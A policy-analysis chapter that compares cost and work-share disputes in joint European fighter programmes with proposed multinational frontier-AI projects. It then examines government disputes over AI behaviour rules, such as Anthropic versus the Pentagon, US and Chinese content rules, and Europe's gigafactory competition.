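Critics of joint programmes often say that costs rise with the square root of the number of partners. Moravcsik traced this rule to a 1976 article by Jean-Laurens Delpech, a senior French official, who asserted that it applies to a weapon's unit cost and that the length of the programme rises with the cube root of the number of countries. With four partners, each aircraft would cost twice as much, and a ten-year programme would take about sixteen years.

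Moravcsik called this a back-of-the-envelope estimate with no empirical basis. In the data he used, joint European fighters cost slightly less on average, for a given level of performance, than those that one European country had developed alone, even before counting the savings from sharing development costs and building more aircraft. The Tornado, whose three partners agreed on their work-shares and kept the programme together, came in no more than 10–15 per cent over budget after adjustments for inflation, exchange rates and changed specifications.

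These findings show that the rule does not always hold, but they do not show that collaboration has no drawbacks. The sample of joint fighters was small, and the measure of performance was rough. Moravcsik also found that joint projects lasted only slightly longer than national ones, but the studies he relied on measured from the start of development. He acknowledged that joint projects might look slower if the time spent harmonising requirements were included. For the Eurofighter, almost six years passed between the first talks in January 1983 and the main development contracts in November 1988.

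In 1988 the British defence ministry expected Britain's share of Eurofighter development to cost £1.8 billion, against £2.75 billion for a British design called the P120. Britain had a third of the programme, so the total for all four countries would have been about £5.4 billion, or roughly twice the cost of the national aircraft. That broadly fits the rule of thumb that the development cost of a joint programme rises with the square root of the number of partners.

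The match is probably partly luck. The two designs differed, both figures were forecasts, and the ministry was trying to persuade the cabinet to choose the joint aircraft. A few years earlier, Heseltine had argued that developing a fighter nationally would cost only 15–20 per cent more than collaborating. The Eurofighter's development cost far more than anyone had forecast in 1988.

Even if the rule held for the total development bill, which is not quite what Delpech claimed, it would be a weak argument against collaboration. If *n* equal partners share a bill that has grown by a factor of √*n*, each pays 1/√*n* of what it would have paid alone, so four partners would each pay half. Collaboration would waste a lot of money overall but still save money for every participating government, which may be why governments tolerate the waste.

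Later evidence has not settled the question. Ritchie, writing in 2025 with access to the British files, has no doubt that collaboration on the Eurofighter caused significant delays and extra costs, but thinks their precise scale is difficult to establish. It is even harder to say how much of any extra cost comes from *juste retour*, because four governments would need four sets of approvals and many meetings even if they let the cheapest company do all the work. The money spent on giving Spain an engine company is a clearer example of the rule's own cost, though Spain would regard some of it as an investment.

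### The quarrels that left no record

Cost studies leave out joint aircraft and ships that were never built. The AFVG fighter cost Britain about £2.5 million, and eight countries spent years on the NFR-90 frigate. Because comparisons of finished fighters or frigates exclude such projects, they make collaboration look better than it is.

Research on disputes over-represents collapses because they attract attention. Parliaments debate them, journalists investigate who was responsible, and historians later ask for the files. In an invented example, partners quarrel over leadership in 40 programmes, settle in 30 and give up in 10. If historians write about nine of the collapses and only six of the settlements, 60 per cent of the quarrels they describe end in collapse, although the true figure is 25 per cent. A reader would conclude that quarrels over leadership are much more likely to end a programme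 than they are.

Smaller disputes in a joint programme can go unnoticed, as two from the Eurofighter show. The partners disagreed for nearly two years about a temporary engine for the first prototypes. Spain delayed signing the development agreement for almost six months, largely over its engine work. It held out until British officials and executives had reassured a visiting Spanish team and the governments had agreed to a side letter. Few people outside the programme had reason to remember either dispute once it was over. Ritchie could describe them because the British ministry had kept monthly progress reports and later opened its files.

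Missing records may also hide proxy disputes. Partners who quietly settle an industrial demand with a subcontract or side letter have no reason to explain that an earlier argument about thrust or radar range was about that demand. The official explanation for a project's collapse may also leave out industrial motives. In 1967 British and French ministers attributed the end of the AFVG to purely financial considerations in a joint communiqué, while British officials privately suspected Dassault.

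A fairer sample would cover the disputes in every joint programme that governments launched, whether or not the weapon was built. Researchers would then need evidence of disputes that officials settled quickly and had no reason to record.

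## What partners in a joint AI project would be dividing

As of early December 2026, no group of states is publicly known to be jointly training a frontier AI model (one of the most capable of its time). Companies have built these models so far. Several states have begun to pool money and computers for AI research, and researchers have drafted plans for a joint AI project, in which governments would fund, build and govern a frontier model. There is no record of disputes within such a project to compare with the fighter talks, but the plans show what partners would have to divide and give some idea of whether a partner could win a larger share by arguing about the model's behaviour.

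### What Europe has started

The nearest thing to a joint AI project is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. The French presidency's press release *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes an open, non-profit research lab that will start with more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD and Germany's Schwarz Digits, have pledged €800 million over five years. The participating countries plan to add 100 million GPU hours a year on public computers (GPUs are the processors that train most AI models).

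That is about 11,400 GPUs running continuously. If each performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for Nvidia's widely used H100 chip, a year's supply comes to about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. A training run on that scale could produce a large model, but it would use the whole year's supply and leave none for the lab's other researchers. According to the press release, the lab's work will also go "beyond large language models", so it may never try to build a rival to the leading chatbots.

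EFAI has no model yet, and Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the lab is not expected to start operating until the second quarter of 2027. The Commission has promised to speed up approval of the consortium that will give the lab a legal form. Until that consortium exists, the seven states have no joint body in which to outvote each other. They do have an advisory committee, and Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) pointed out to Polish readers that committee member Piotr Sankowski is a Pole.

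Europe's other schemes divide computers or money without producing a joint model. *Compute for Good* describes EuroHPC, which pools supercomputers among 35 states, the Commission and private partners. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the EU is offering €10 billion towards seven sites, each with at least 100,000 advanced chips, which companies can bid to build. *Europe’s billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) describes an industrial AI programme of more than €10 billion that 19 EU countries support. Eight large European companies have also promised to work together on AI projects, according to *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (Hürriyet Daily News).

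Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, is trying something closer to the opposite of *juste retour*. Kooperation international's *European Sovereignty in AI* reports that the agency is running a €125 million competition to create three European frontier labs. Up to ten teams start, and each can receive up to €25 million. SPRIND drops the weaker teams along the way, so a country whose teams all lose gets no lab.

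Countries would pool resources on AI for much the same reason they do on fighters. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but that several together could preserve some independence.

### MAGIC and the plans for a "CERN for AI"

The most ambitious early plan was a single laboratory for the whole world. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed giving it a monopoly on advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. Member states would ban everyone else from training runs above a set size. The paper suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations, which EFAI could pass with less than three days of its planned computing time.

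MAGIC would keep its computers at one very secure site, cut off from the internet, in a neutral country such as Singapore. The consortium would therefore hold the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Members would share the benefits "equitably", at first scientific discoveries and later also profits if the models proved safe enough to deploy. The paper includes no voting rule and no behaviour specification, a document setting out how the model should act, what it should refuse and whose instructions take priority. *Taking control* (2023), a companion paper, would have world leaders and AI experts decide when innovation is safe, but it leaves open whose judgement prevails when the leaders disagree.

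MAGIC, which no government has adopted, also separates membership from access. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted as many countries as possible to join the ban but far fewer people to take part in the most advanced research, and they wanted the consortium to vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member states. A government could thus give up its own frontier AI and have no engineer who knew how the joint model worked. In a fighter program, that would be like paying for the aircraft without having any engineers on the design team.

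Other plans take CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, as their model. Each member state sends two delegates to CERN's governing council, while associate members pay less and have limited voting rights. The Science|Business viewpoint article *The European Commission is playing with words* stresses that a treaty secures CERN's funding for decades and that its scientists eventually take their knowledge home. That knowledge can benefit a country even if it wins no contracts from CERN.

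The most developed version is *Building CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It proposes a board of member representatives and two independent expert boards, one for the institution's mission and one for scaling and deployment. The expert boards would check the work against the institution's goals and values, so they would probably be the first to argue about the model's behaviour. The member countries would keep ultimate control. Initially these would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, plus trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

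The project's sites would be harder to share. CFG asked for €35 billion over three years in an earlier report, summarised in ICFG's *CERN for AI press release*. CFG's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* calls for about 200,000 Nvidia superchips on at most five campuses, linked by fast connections. If all 30 EU and EEA countries joined along with Britain, Switzerland and Canada, at least 28 of the 33 members would have no campus. CFG lists benefit-sharing among the plan's four most critical elements, and having so few sites would make it necessary.

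Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, supports the idea but thinks it is far from ready. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he writes that the biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan, especially one that fits the incentives of companies and countries. Weapons negotiators spend years fitting plans to those incentives.

### An Intelsat for AGI

Two papers from the research organisation Forethought go into much more detail. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes, so a scientific laboratory or a military project is a poor model for governing it. It argues that a better model is Intelsat, the international organisation that countries founded in 1964 to own a global satellite communications system. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns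 this into a design with a draft treaty. Its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong and does not currently plan to develop the design further.

Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would invest in proportion to their equity, which would also determine their votes. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. A further 10 per cent would go to all countries "in good standing", a status that requires them to stop training frontier models. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would get no votes.

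Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52 per cent of the votes, could take them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These include deploying a model, releasing its weights and setting its "alignment targets", the fundamental parts of the behaviour specification. The United States could block any of them, because everyone else together has only 48 per cent, and so could any four founders. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and only countries' shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, just over two thirds, and the founders' consent would be the only real check on it.

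The project would pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. Half the data centres would be in the United States and the rest in the other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that two thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them. Investors would receive returns on their equity. Non-member countries in good standing would get cheap but restricted access to the models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

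Forethought gives the United States so much because it doubts that Washington would otherwise join. The other countries could bargain by, for instance, withholding chipmaking equipment or threatening to start their own programme, which Forethought calls an "Airbus for AGI".

Another proposal avoids a joint builder. *Preamble for LessWrong* describes a model in which companies develop AGI, and people and governments around the world buy shares in them. This would spread the revenue but leave authority over the design with the companies, subject to whatever rules governments set.

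### How the parts match a weapons programme

The behaviour specification most closely corresponds to an operational requirement, since both state what the product must do before anyone has shown that it can. Design authority corresponds to control over training and the weights. A specification cannot cover every case, so the people who train the model decide which examples to show it, which faults to fix first and when its behaviour is close enough to the specification. Whoever holds the weights can change those decisions later.

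Forethought's design splits this authority between a company, which would train the model, and the founders, who would hold the parts of the encrypted weights. But the company's engineers would presumably have to work with the complete weights during training, so the split would protect the other partners mainly after training ended. The engineers would also be the only people who knew in detail how to build the next model.

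Work-share corresponds to the data centres, the development contracts, access to the model and the revenue. The United States would provide 52 per cent of the investment and host half the data centres, which is very close to *juste retour*. The other eight founders would provide 15 per cent of the investment and host the other half. That is far more than their share of the investment, but a country learns little about training a model by hosting a data centre. A country with a large data centre and no share in the training could end up like Spain's CASA, with plenty of work but little practice in designing the whole product.

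Some plans would use these benefits to attract partners. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, a campaigner's proposal, would give the first seven labs and states to join "significant economic and decision-making benefits". GCAP's founders have a similar advantage over any later partner.

AI has national champions too, as the arms industry does. All three companies that Forethought names as possible contractors are American or American-owned, so the other founders would be helping to pay for a foreign industry's progress. France would have similar reasons to care how a European lab treated Mistral, its leading AI developer. *Frontier AI Initiative*, the think tank CFG's comment on an earlier European plan, welcomes the idea that a public lab should eventually hand over "incubated champions" to private investors. Governments that had paid for the lab would want to know which country those champions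 would be based in.

### Where the match fails

A thrust requirement can exclude an engine maker, but requiring an AI model to refuse to help make biological weapons excludes no serious developer, because they can all train a model to refuse, at least most of the time. The same is true of most rules about honesty, politeness or political balance.

Some requirements, though, would favour particular companies. A demand for excellent answers in Polish would favour a developer with a lot of Polish text. A demand that inspectors see all the training data might rule out a company that keeps its data secret. Technical requirements outside the behaviour specification could be even more selective. Software written for Nvidia's chips often needs changes before it runs well on AMD's, so a compatibility rule could decide who supplies a lab's computers. A government that wanted to steer a contract towards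 its own company would usually do better to argue about chips, languages or inspections than about values, which is a serious weakness in applying the proxy claim to AI.

Partners can also copy a model and retrain it. As a hypothetical example, if a joint model cost €5 billion to develop and €20 million of further training could change how it handles a sensitive subject, a national version would cost 0.4 per cent as much as the original. Unlike partners in a fighter project, AI partners who disagree could often each have the version they want for very little extra money.

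However, some rules work only if every version of a model follows them. If one partner can remove the refusal to help with biological weapons, the refusal protects nobody. Forethought's draft treaty therefore defines a "secure" model partly as one that nobody can realistically make unsafe. This requirement is almost the reverse of GCAP's "Freedom of Modification", and it would prevent partners from settling a dispute by each taking a copy. Partners would have to decide which rules to fix for everyone and which to leave to each country, and they might fight hardest over that decision.

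A specification is also easier to revise than an airframe. An air force must live with an unwanted wing area for decades, but a partner that loses an argument about the rules on medical advice can try again at the next revision. The right to approve revisions may therefore be worth more than any single rule.

Leaving a joint AI project would be harder than leaving was for France, which in 1985 had Dassault's own design to fall back on. Members of MAGIC or of Forethought's project would have stopped training their own frontier models, so a country that left would start far behind. MAGIC's members would also restrict chip exports to non-members, and Forethought's project would exclude countries not in good standing from AI-related trade. Researchers would therefore rarely see what a country built after leaving, so they could seldom apply the exit test.

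The comparison is weakest for rules about whose instructions take priority. A behaviour specification can determine whose orders a model follows when the project's board, a member government, the company running it and an ordinary user want different things, whereas a fighter's weight does not determine who may give the pilot orders. Under Forethought's proposal, for example, members promise not to use AI to violate the sovereignty of countries in good standing. For the model itself to uphold that promise, its specification would have to require it to refuse such an instruction even from the United States, which holds 52 per cent of the votes. Partners who disagreed about that rule would be arguing openly about power.

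### Would arguments about behaviour hide other fights?

Suppose that countries A, B and C pay 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the cost of a joint model, and that A's company trains it. B insists that the model send people to a doctor instead of diagnosing illnesses. A and C want it to diagnose. Selling access to the model for medical use would earn the partners €800 million a year, of which B would receive €240 million. But B's national medical software company would lose €300 million a year in sales. B's health minister argues that only someone who can be held responsible should make a diagnosis.

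Anyone who suspects that a dispute over the model's behaviour hides another dispute would look first at the money. B would be €60 million a year worse off if the model could diagnose, and its software company would be much worse off than that. B's minister can defend caution about patients' health in any parliament, but could hardly ask patients to wait longer for a diagnosis to protect a software company. Weapons partnerships often leave their industrial aims out of the formal agreement, and an AI partnership might do the same.

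The voting rules could make the temptation stronger. In Forethought's design the United States can take ordinary decisions alone, and these might well include the choice of contractors. Four smaller founders that felt cheated over contracts could not overturn the decision, but they could block the behaviour specification until they got a better deal, which would give them a reason to look for objections to it. They might also openly link their objections to a demand for more work, as France did in 1985 when it asked for a larger share on the grounds that its navy needed extra aircraft.

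The partners could test the money explanation by offering B's company a contract to build the medical version of the model. If B then dropped its objection, revenue clearly mattered to it. But B might have been sincerely worried about patients and decided the contract outweighed that concern.

Others would say that states disagree about values because their citizens do. Countries have different laws on speech, privacy, religion and medicine, and most of these differences predate AI companies. B's doctors and courts may have insisted on human responsibility for decades. Forethought favours a coalition of democracies partly because it expects them to be better at moral reflection and compromise. A narrower membership would probably reduce such disagreements, but the nine founders would still have many.

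B's treatment of its own company would be good evidence of whether its objection is sincere. If B already forbids the company's software to diagnose patients without a doctor, its objection to the joint model is consistent and probably sincere. If the software does so every day, the minister would need to explain why the joint model should be treated differently. The partners could also offer B a version that doesn't diagnose people in B and let the other countries choose their own rules. A government that cared mainly about its own patients should accept. If B wanted the rule everywhere, it might be worried about patients abroad or about its company's exports.

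Partners without a company to protect would also be a useful comparison. Luxembourg, for example, belongs to EFAI but has no leading AI developer. If it argued as hard as France did about a model's behaviour, industrial interests would be a poor explanation for its position.

The remaining answer is that the question is misplaced, because rules about behaviour are also rules about control. In *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?*, SPRIND takes roughly this view of the whole technology, telling applicants that "Frontier AI encodes values and power". Suppose B offers to let the model diagnose, provided that instructions from B's health authority override the project's rules inside B. A refuses, because its company would have to answer to three governments. The two countries now agree about medicine but are still in dispute. The minister's first demand may still have been sincere,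 since B may have cared about both the diagnoses and who decides on them, and found the power to decide harder to give up.

This resembles the argument that control of a fighter's design is a military need, but it is stronger for AI. A rule that puts B's health authority first gives B direct control over part of the product, which a weight limit does not. The argument still does not fit every case, because a dispute about how bluntly a model should criticise a user's poem would have little to do with power.

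Sincere disagreement is a more credible starting assumption for AI than it was for fighters, because most behaviour rules do not determine who builds the system and partners can often afford separate versions. The money explanation becomes more plausible when a rule opens or closes a market, as B's did, or when a partner can object to something else only by blocking the specification. Disputes over whose instructions take priority can be taken at face value. How common each kind of dispute would be depends largely on who holds the weights. If every partner had a complete copy, B could retrain its own without needing the others to agree. If the partners had locked the weights, B would have to win a vote on the behaviour of everyone's model, and A would have good reason to ask whether B had another motive.

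## What existing disputes over AI behaviour suggest

The closest evidence on how partners in a joint AI project might disagree comes from disputes over government demands on AI companies. The comparison is imperfect because these disputes were between one government and one or more suppliers, nobody had a vote, and the unhappy side could usually leave. They are still useful because each began with a rule about what a model may do or say, and the commercial interests are fairly easy to see.

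### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-documented case is the 2026 conflict between Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out mostly undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms of use allowed the military to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations with Claude, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine would kill without a human decision. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing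 these limits.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to replace every limit with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

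When they met on 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would either exclude it as a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March.

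Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that Anthropic did not meet the first law's definition of a supply-chain risk. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the second law by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for regulating AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

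On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in mid-November. A Korean report, 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, relays the BBC's news of 5 October that the Pentagon had already stopped using Claude, later than planned because so many systems contained it. A week later, the technology chief of Palantir, a large military software supplier, said that the change had not affected operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic had won in one court and lost in the other, and it had no Pentagon business.

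### Two uses, or who decides

Two parties can agree on everything a model may do today and still disagree about who decides what it may do later. Suppose the law already forbade every kind of mass surveillance that Anthropic's terms forbade. The two sides' wordings would then permit the same surveillance. If Congress later relaxed the law, or government lawyers reinterpreted it, the department could begin the newly lawful surveillance under an "all lawful uses" clause, but under Anthropic's terms it would first need the company's agreement.

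Hegseth's own statements suggest that the department's main concern was Anthropic having a veto. He called the company's worries understandable but then objected to a veto, and after the talks failed he accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The department had also tolerated both limits while it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and signed the 2025 agreement.

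The deal that OpenAI made within hours of the break supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes the contract, which permits "all lawful purposes" consistent with the law, operational requirements and established oversight protocols. OpenAI says the agreement also protects red lines, including one on autonomous weapons. *All Lawful Use*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, records the suspicion that OpenAI's safeguards must be weaker, since Hegseth had just refused Anthropic the same terms. OpenAI runs its models only in the cloud, with its own safety software, and says it can check independently that nobody crosses the lines. On paper, that safeguard is stronger than Anthropic's position, since Anthropic had no means of checking.

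If the department objected to any outside restraint, it should have objected to that software too. Perhaps it minded a company's written prohibition more than its technical checks, because a prohibition makes it explicit that the company has the last word. Or perhaps it was angry with Anthropic in particular. The California court took the second view, and found that officials wanted to make a public example of the company for its "arrogance".

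The department's position has a military argument behind it, similar to the argument for controlling a fighter's design. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute think tank, Thayer (2026) objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told the court that Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. A commander could hardly plan an operation that depended on such a call. But the proposal would have loosened the limits, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

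The demand for all lawful uses passes the timing test (whether a demand came before or after the talks stalled), since the department made it at the start of the negotiations. The department also went on to apply it to every supplier. The claim that Anthropic was a security risk fails the test. The department had identified no supply-chain risk from the company before 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the designation. On 4 March, with the designation formally complete, Michael emailed Amodei about a revised contract and wrote "I think we are very close here". A government that feared sabotage would not have been close to signing. The security argument looks like a pretext for a dispute over authority, or over Anthropic's public criticism, rather than over money.

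The user test (whether the people who would use a feature asked for it) gives a weaker result. According to Stanciuc, the appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The incident the government's lawyers kept raising in California involved a public health agency using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic said its government customers had otherwise given it only positive feedback. If military users had been asking for either of the two prohibited uses, the department would have had strong reason to tell the court.

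Financial interest doesn't explain Anthropic's conduct well. The company knew when it refused that it risked losing far more than the $200 million agreement, and it later told the appeals court that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A reputation for firmness may win it customers and staff elsewhere, but that gain is speculative, while the loss is large and immediate. The department also seems unlikely to have been clearing the way for a competitor. OpenAI, Google and xAI (the maker of the Grok models) all stood to gain business, but Michael kept negotiating with Anthropic for days after OpenAI had its deal.

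People at Anthropic's competitors also acted contrary to what commercial interest would predict. According to the docket at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did four technology trade associations. The associations had their own interest in the case, since any of their members might one day refuse a Pentagon demand.

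After the break, the department bought from several suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Michael saying that relying on one model had been a mistake whatever happened with Anthropic. This is weak evidence of the department's motives, because every large customer would like more than one supplier. The switch does show how easily the department could leave, since it replaced Claude in about seven months, whereas France took some fifteen years to get from the fighter talks to a Rafale in service.

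A member of a joint AI project could not leave as easily if it had given up training its own frontier models, so it would have to pursue the same disagreement inside the project. The body that trained the model would be in Anthropic's position and the member's armed forces in the Pentagon's. This is a problem for plans that depend on the United States. Forethought's design would let any four of the nine founders block a change to the core of the behaviour specification. An administration that would not accept two contractual limits from an American company may not accept a veto from four foreign governments, even over uses it has no plans for. It might be more patient with allies than with a contractor, though, and a later administration might take a different view.

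### American neutrality and Chinese socialist values

Governments have also made demands about what models say. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier that breaks the terms and doesn't correct the breach may have to pay for its model's removal. Despite requiring neutrality, the order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology.

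The company with the most obvious reason to welcome the order was xAI, which had marketed Grok as an alternative to politically correct chatbots. But the rule probably didn't give xAI much of an advantage. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge the answers of 24 models to political questions. Respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left, OpenAI's the most and xAI's the second most. The government also kept buying from xAI's competitors, and by the end of September 2025 federal agencies could get models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for a dollar or less per agency.

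The demand would almost certainly have survived even if no company had gained from it. Conservatives had been complaining about biased models since well before the order, especially after Google's image generator produced racially diverse Vikings and popes in early 2024, an episode the order refers to. Politicians gained from taking up the complaint, but the proxy claim is about industrial interests. The order resembles the Pentagon dispute in that it leaves a government agency to decide whether a supplier has been neutral enough.

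The order's example applies only partly to a joint project. The order covers what the government buys and leaves companies free to sell other versions to everyone else. Partners who disagreed about political balance could likewise use different versions, unless one of them insisted that its version be the only one.

China's rules go much further. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms national unity. A technical standard of February 2024 set numerical thresholds for compliance. Developers must keep a bank of questions that a model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those used in the test. It must also refuse no more than 5 per cent of the questions it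 should answer, so a developer cannot pass by making the model refuse everything.

Chinese developers benefit from having few foreign competitors at home, and the rules make it harder for foreign companies to enter. But OpenAI itself cut off access from China in 2024, and the burden of testing and registration falls mainly on Chinese companies. The Communist Party had also controlled newspapers, broadcasting and the internet for decades before any of these companies sold chatbots, so Beijing would probably want the rules even if China had no AI developers.

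The drafting of the Chinese rules allows something like the concession test, which looks at what a government gives up under pressure. A draft of April 2023 required generated content to be true and accurate, and gave developers three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content. After companies and lawyers objected, the final version required only effective measures to improve accuracy, dropped the retraining deadline, and exempted services that the public in China cannot use, but it kept the requirement on socialist values. Officials relaxed other rules to help the industry but not that one, as one would expect if the political aim was sincere and mattered more to them than the companies did.

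The retraining of one Chinese model abroad shows that partners could sometimes avoid such a fight with little effort. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. The following month Perplexity, an American search company, released a version that it had retrained on about 40,000 prompts to answer questions the original avoided, such as those on Taiwan or the Tiananmen Square massacre. Perplexity reported that the model's reasoning was about as good as before. The company could do this without persuading Beijing to change its rules because DeepSeek had published the weights, whereas the plans for joint projects mostly keep them locked.

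### What people want from AI models

Politicians could be exaggerating the differences between their countries' values. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018), the largest international study of how machines should make moral choices, suggests that the differences are real but often a matter of degree. It collected almost 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. On average, the chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher for young characters than for old ones. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Middle Eastern countries, and the preference for sparing women was stronger in a largely Latin American group. People almost everywhere preferred to save more lives.

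The participants were volunteers who had found a website, and many were young men, so the country averages are rough. Deciding whom a car should hit is also very different from deciding how bluntly a chatbot should answer.

Two later studies are closer to the subject. Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people from 75 countries what they wanted from language models and had them rate replies in about 8,000 live conversations with 21 models. People's topics and preferred models varied with their background. But the study averaged 20 people per country, too few to show much about any one nation, and only its British and American samples were representative. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. People's preferences varied far more than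 the replies of 21 leading models did, so a user who disliked one model's answers could not easily find another that answered differently.

These studies suggest that sincere disagreement between partners is quite likely. They also show a lot of disagreement within countries, which complicates any claim to speak for a nation's values. Suppose 60 per cent of people in country A and 40 per cent in country B want a model to give its own opinion on moral questions. Each government can truthfully report what its majority wants, yet two people picked at random, one from each country, would agree 48 per cent of the time. B's government therefore has some freedom in how hard it presses the point, and its companies' interests may influence that decision even though the difference in values is real. In the terms used for weapons, the requirement would be sincere but would not fully explain the strength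 of the objection.

These surveys did not involve governments negotiating, and respondents did not have to give up money or influence to get the rule they preferred. A respondent who chooses caution in medical advice may care less about it after learning that it would delay a diagnosis.

Some developers have tried to write rules from public input. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They cast more than 38,000 votes on 1,127 statements. Participants formed two groups with different outlooks but agreed on most statements. The resulting rules overlapped by roughly half with Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained one small model on each set. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's rules showed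 less social bias.

That is encouraging for anyone who hopes partners could settle a behaviour specification by consulting their citizens, but the participants all came from one country and had nothing to divide among themselves. The organisers also had to decide which statements to merge or discard, and how much agreement was enough. In 2025, OpenAI ran a broader exercise. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge model replies and compared the results with its own specification. Where people disagreed with its rules, it changed some and declined to change others. OpenAI consulted the public but kept the final decision, which is the part a member government would care about most.

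### Open bidding for the gigafactories

Europe's competition over AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training and running models, is openly about who gets a share, not about how models behave. The European Commission had up to five sites in mind when it invited expressions of interest in 2025, and it received 76 proposals covering 60 sites in 16 countries. The EU now plans to support seven, so even if only those 60 sites were still in contention, 53 would go unsupported.

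Governments have openly backed their own sites, citing jobs, investment and national capability. Poland proposed a joint site with Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia. In Germany, Deutsche Telekom, Ionos and the Schwarz group discussed a joint bid in 2025 but could not agree on one and prepared separate bids. None of them needed to support their case with claims about how a rival's data centre would affect the honesty of models.

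This openness is evidence against any strong version of the proxy claim, in which fights over benefits must be presented as fights about something else. Dassault's demand for 51 per cent of the work on the FCAS fighter and Europe's pressure on Airbus to choose a European engine for the A400M were just as public. The five tests add little here, because the bidders have already said what they want.

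Technical criteria could still hide a preference for one site. Suppose the judges award 20 points out of 100 for low-carbon electricity. France, with its nuclear power stations, would score well, and Poland, which still burns a lot of coal, would score badly. A French official could defend the criterion entirely on climate grounds, and might do so sincerely. It would still select a country, as a thrust requirement selects an engine maker. Most rules about a model's behaviour cannot select a country this way.

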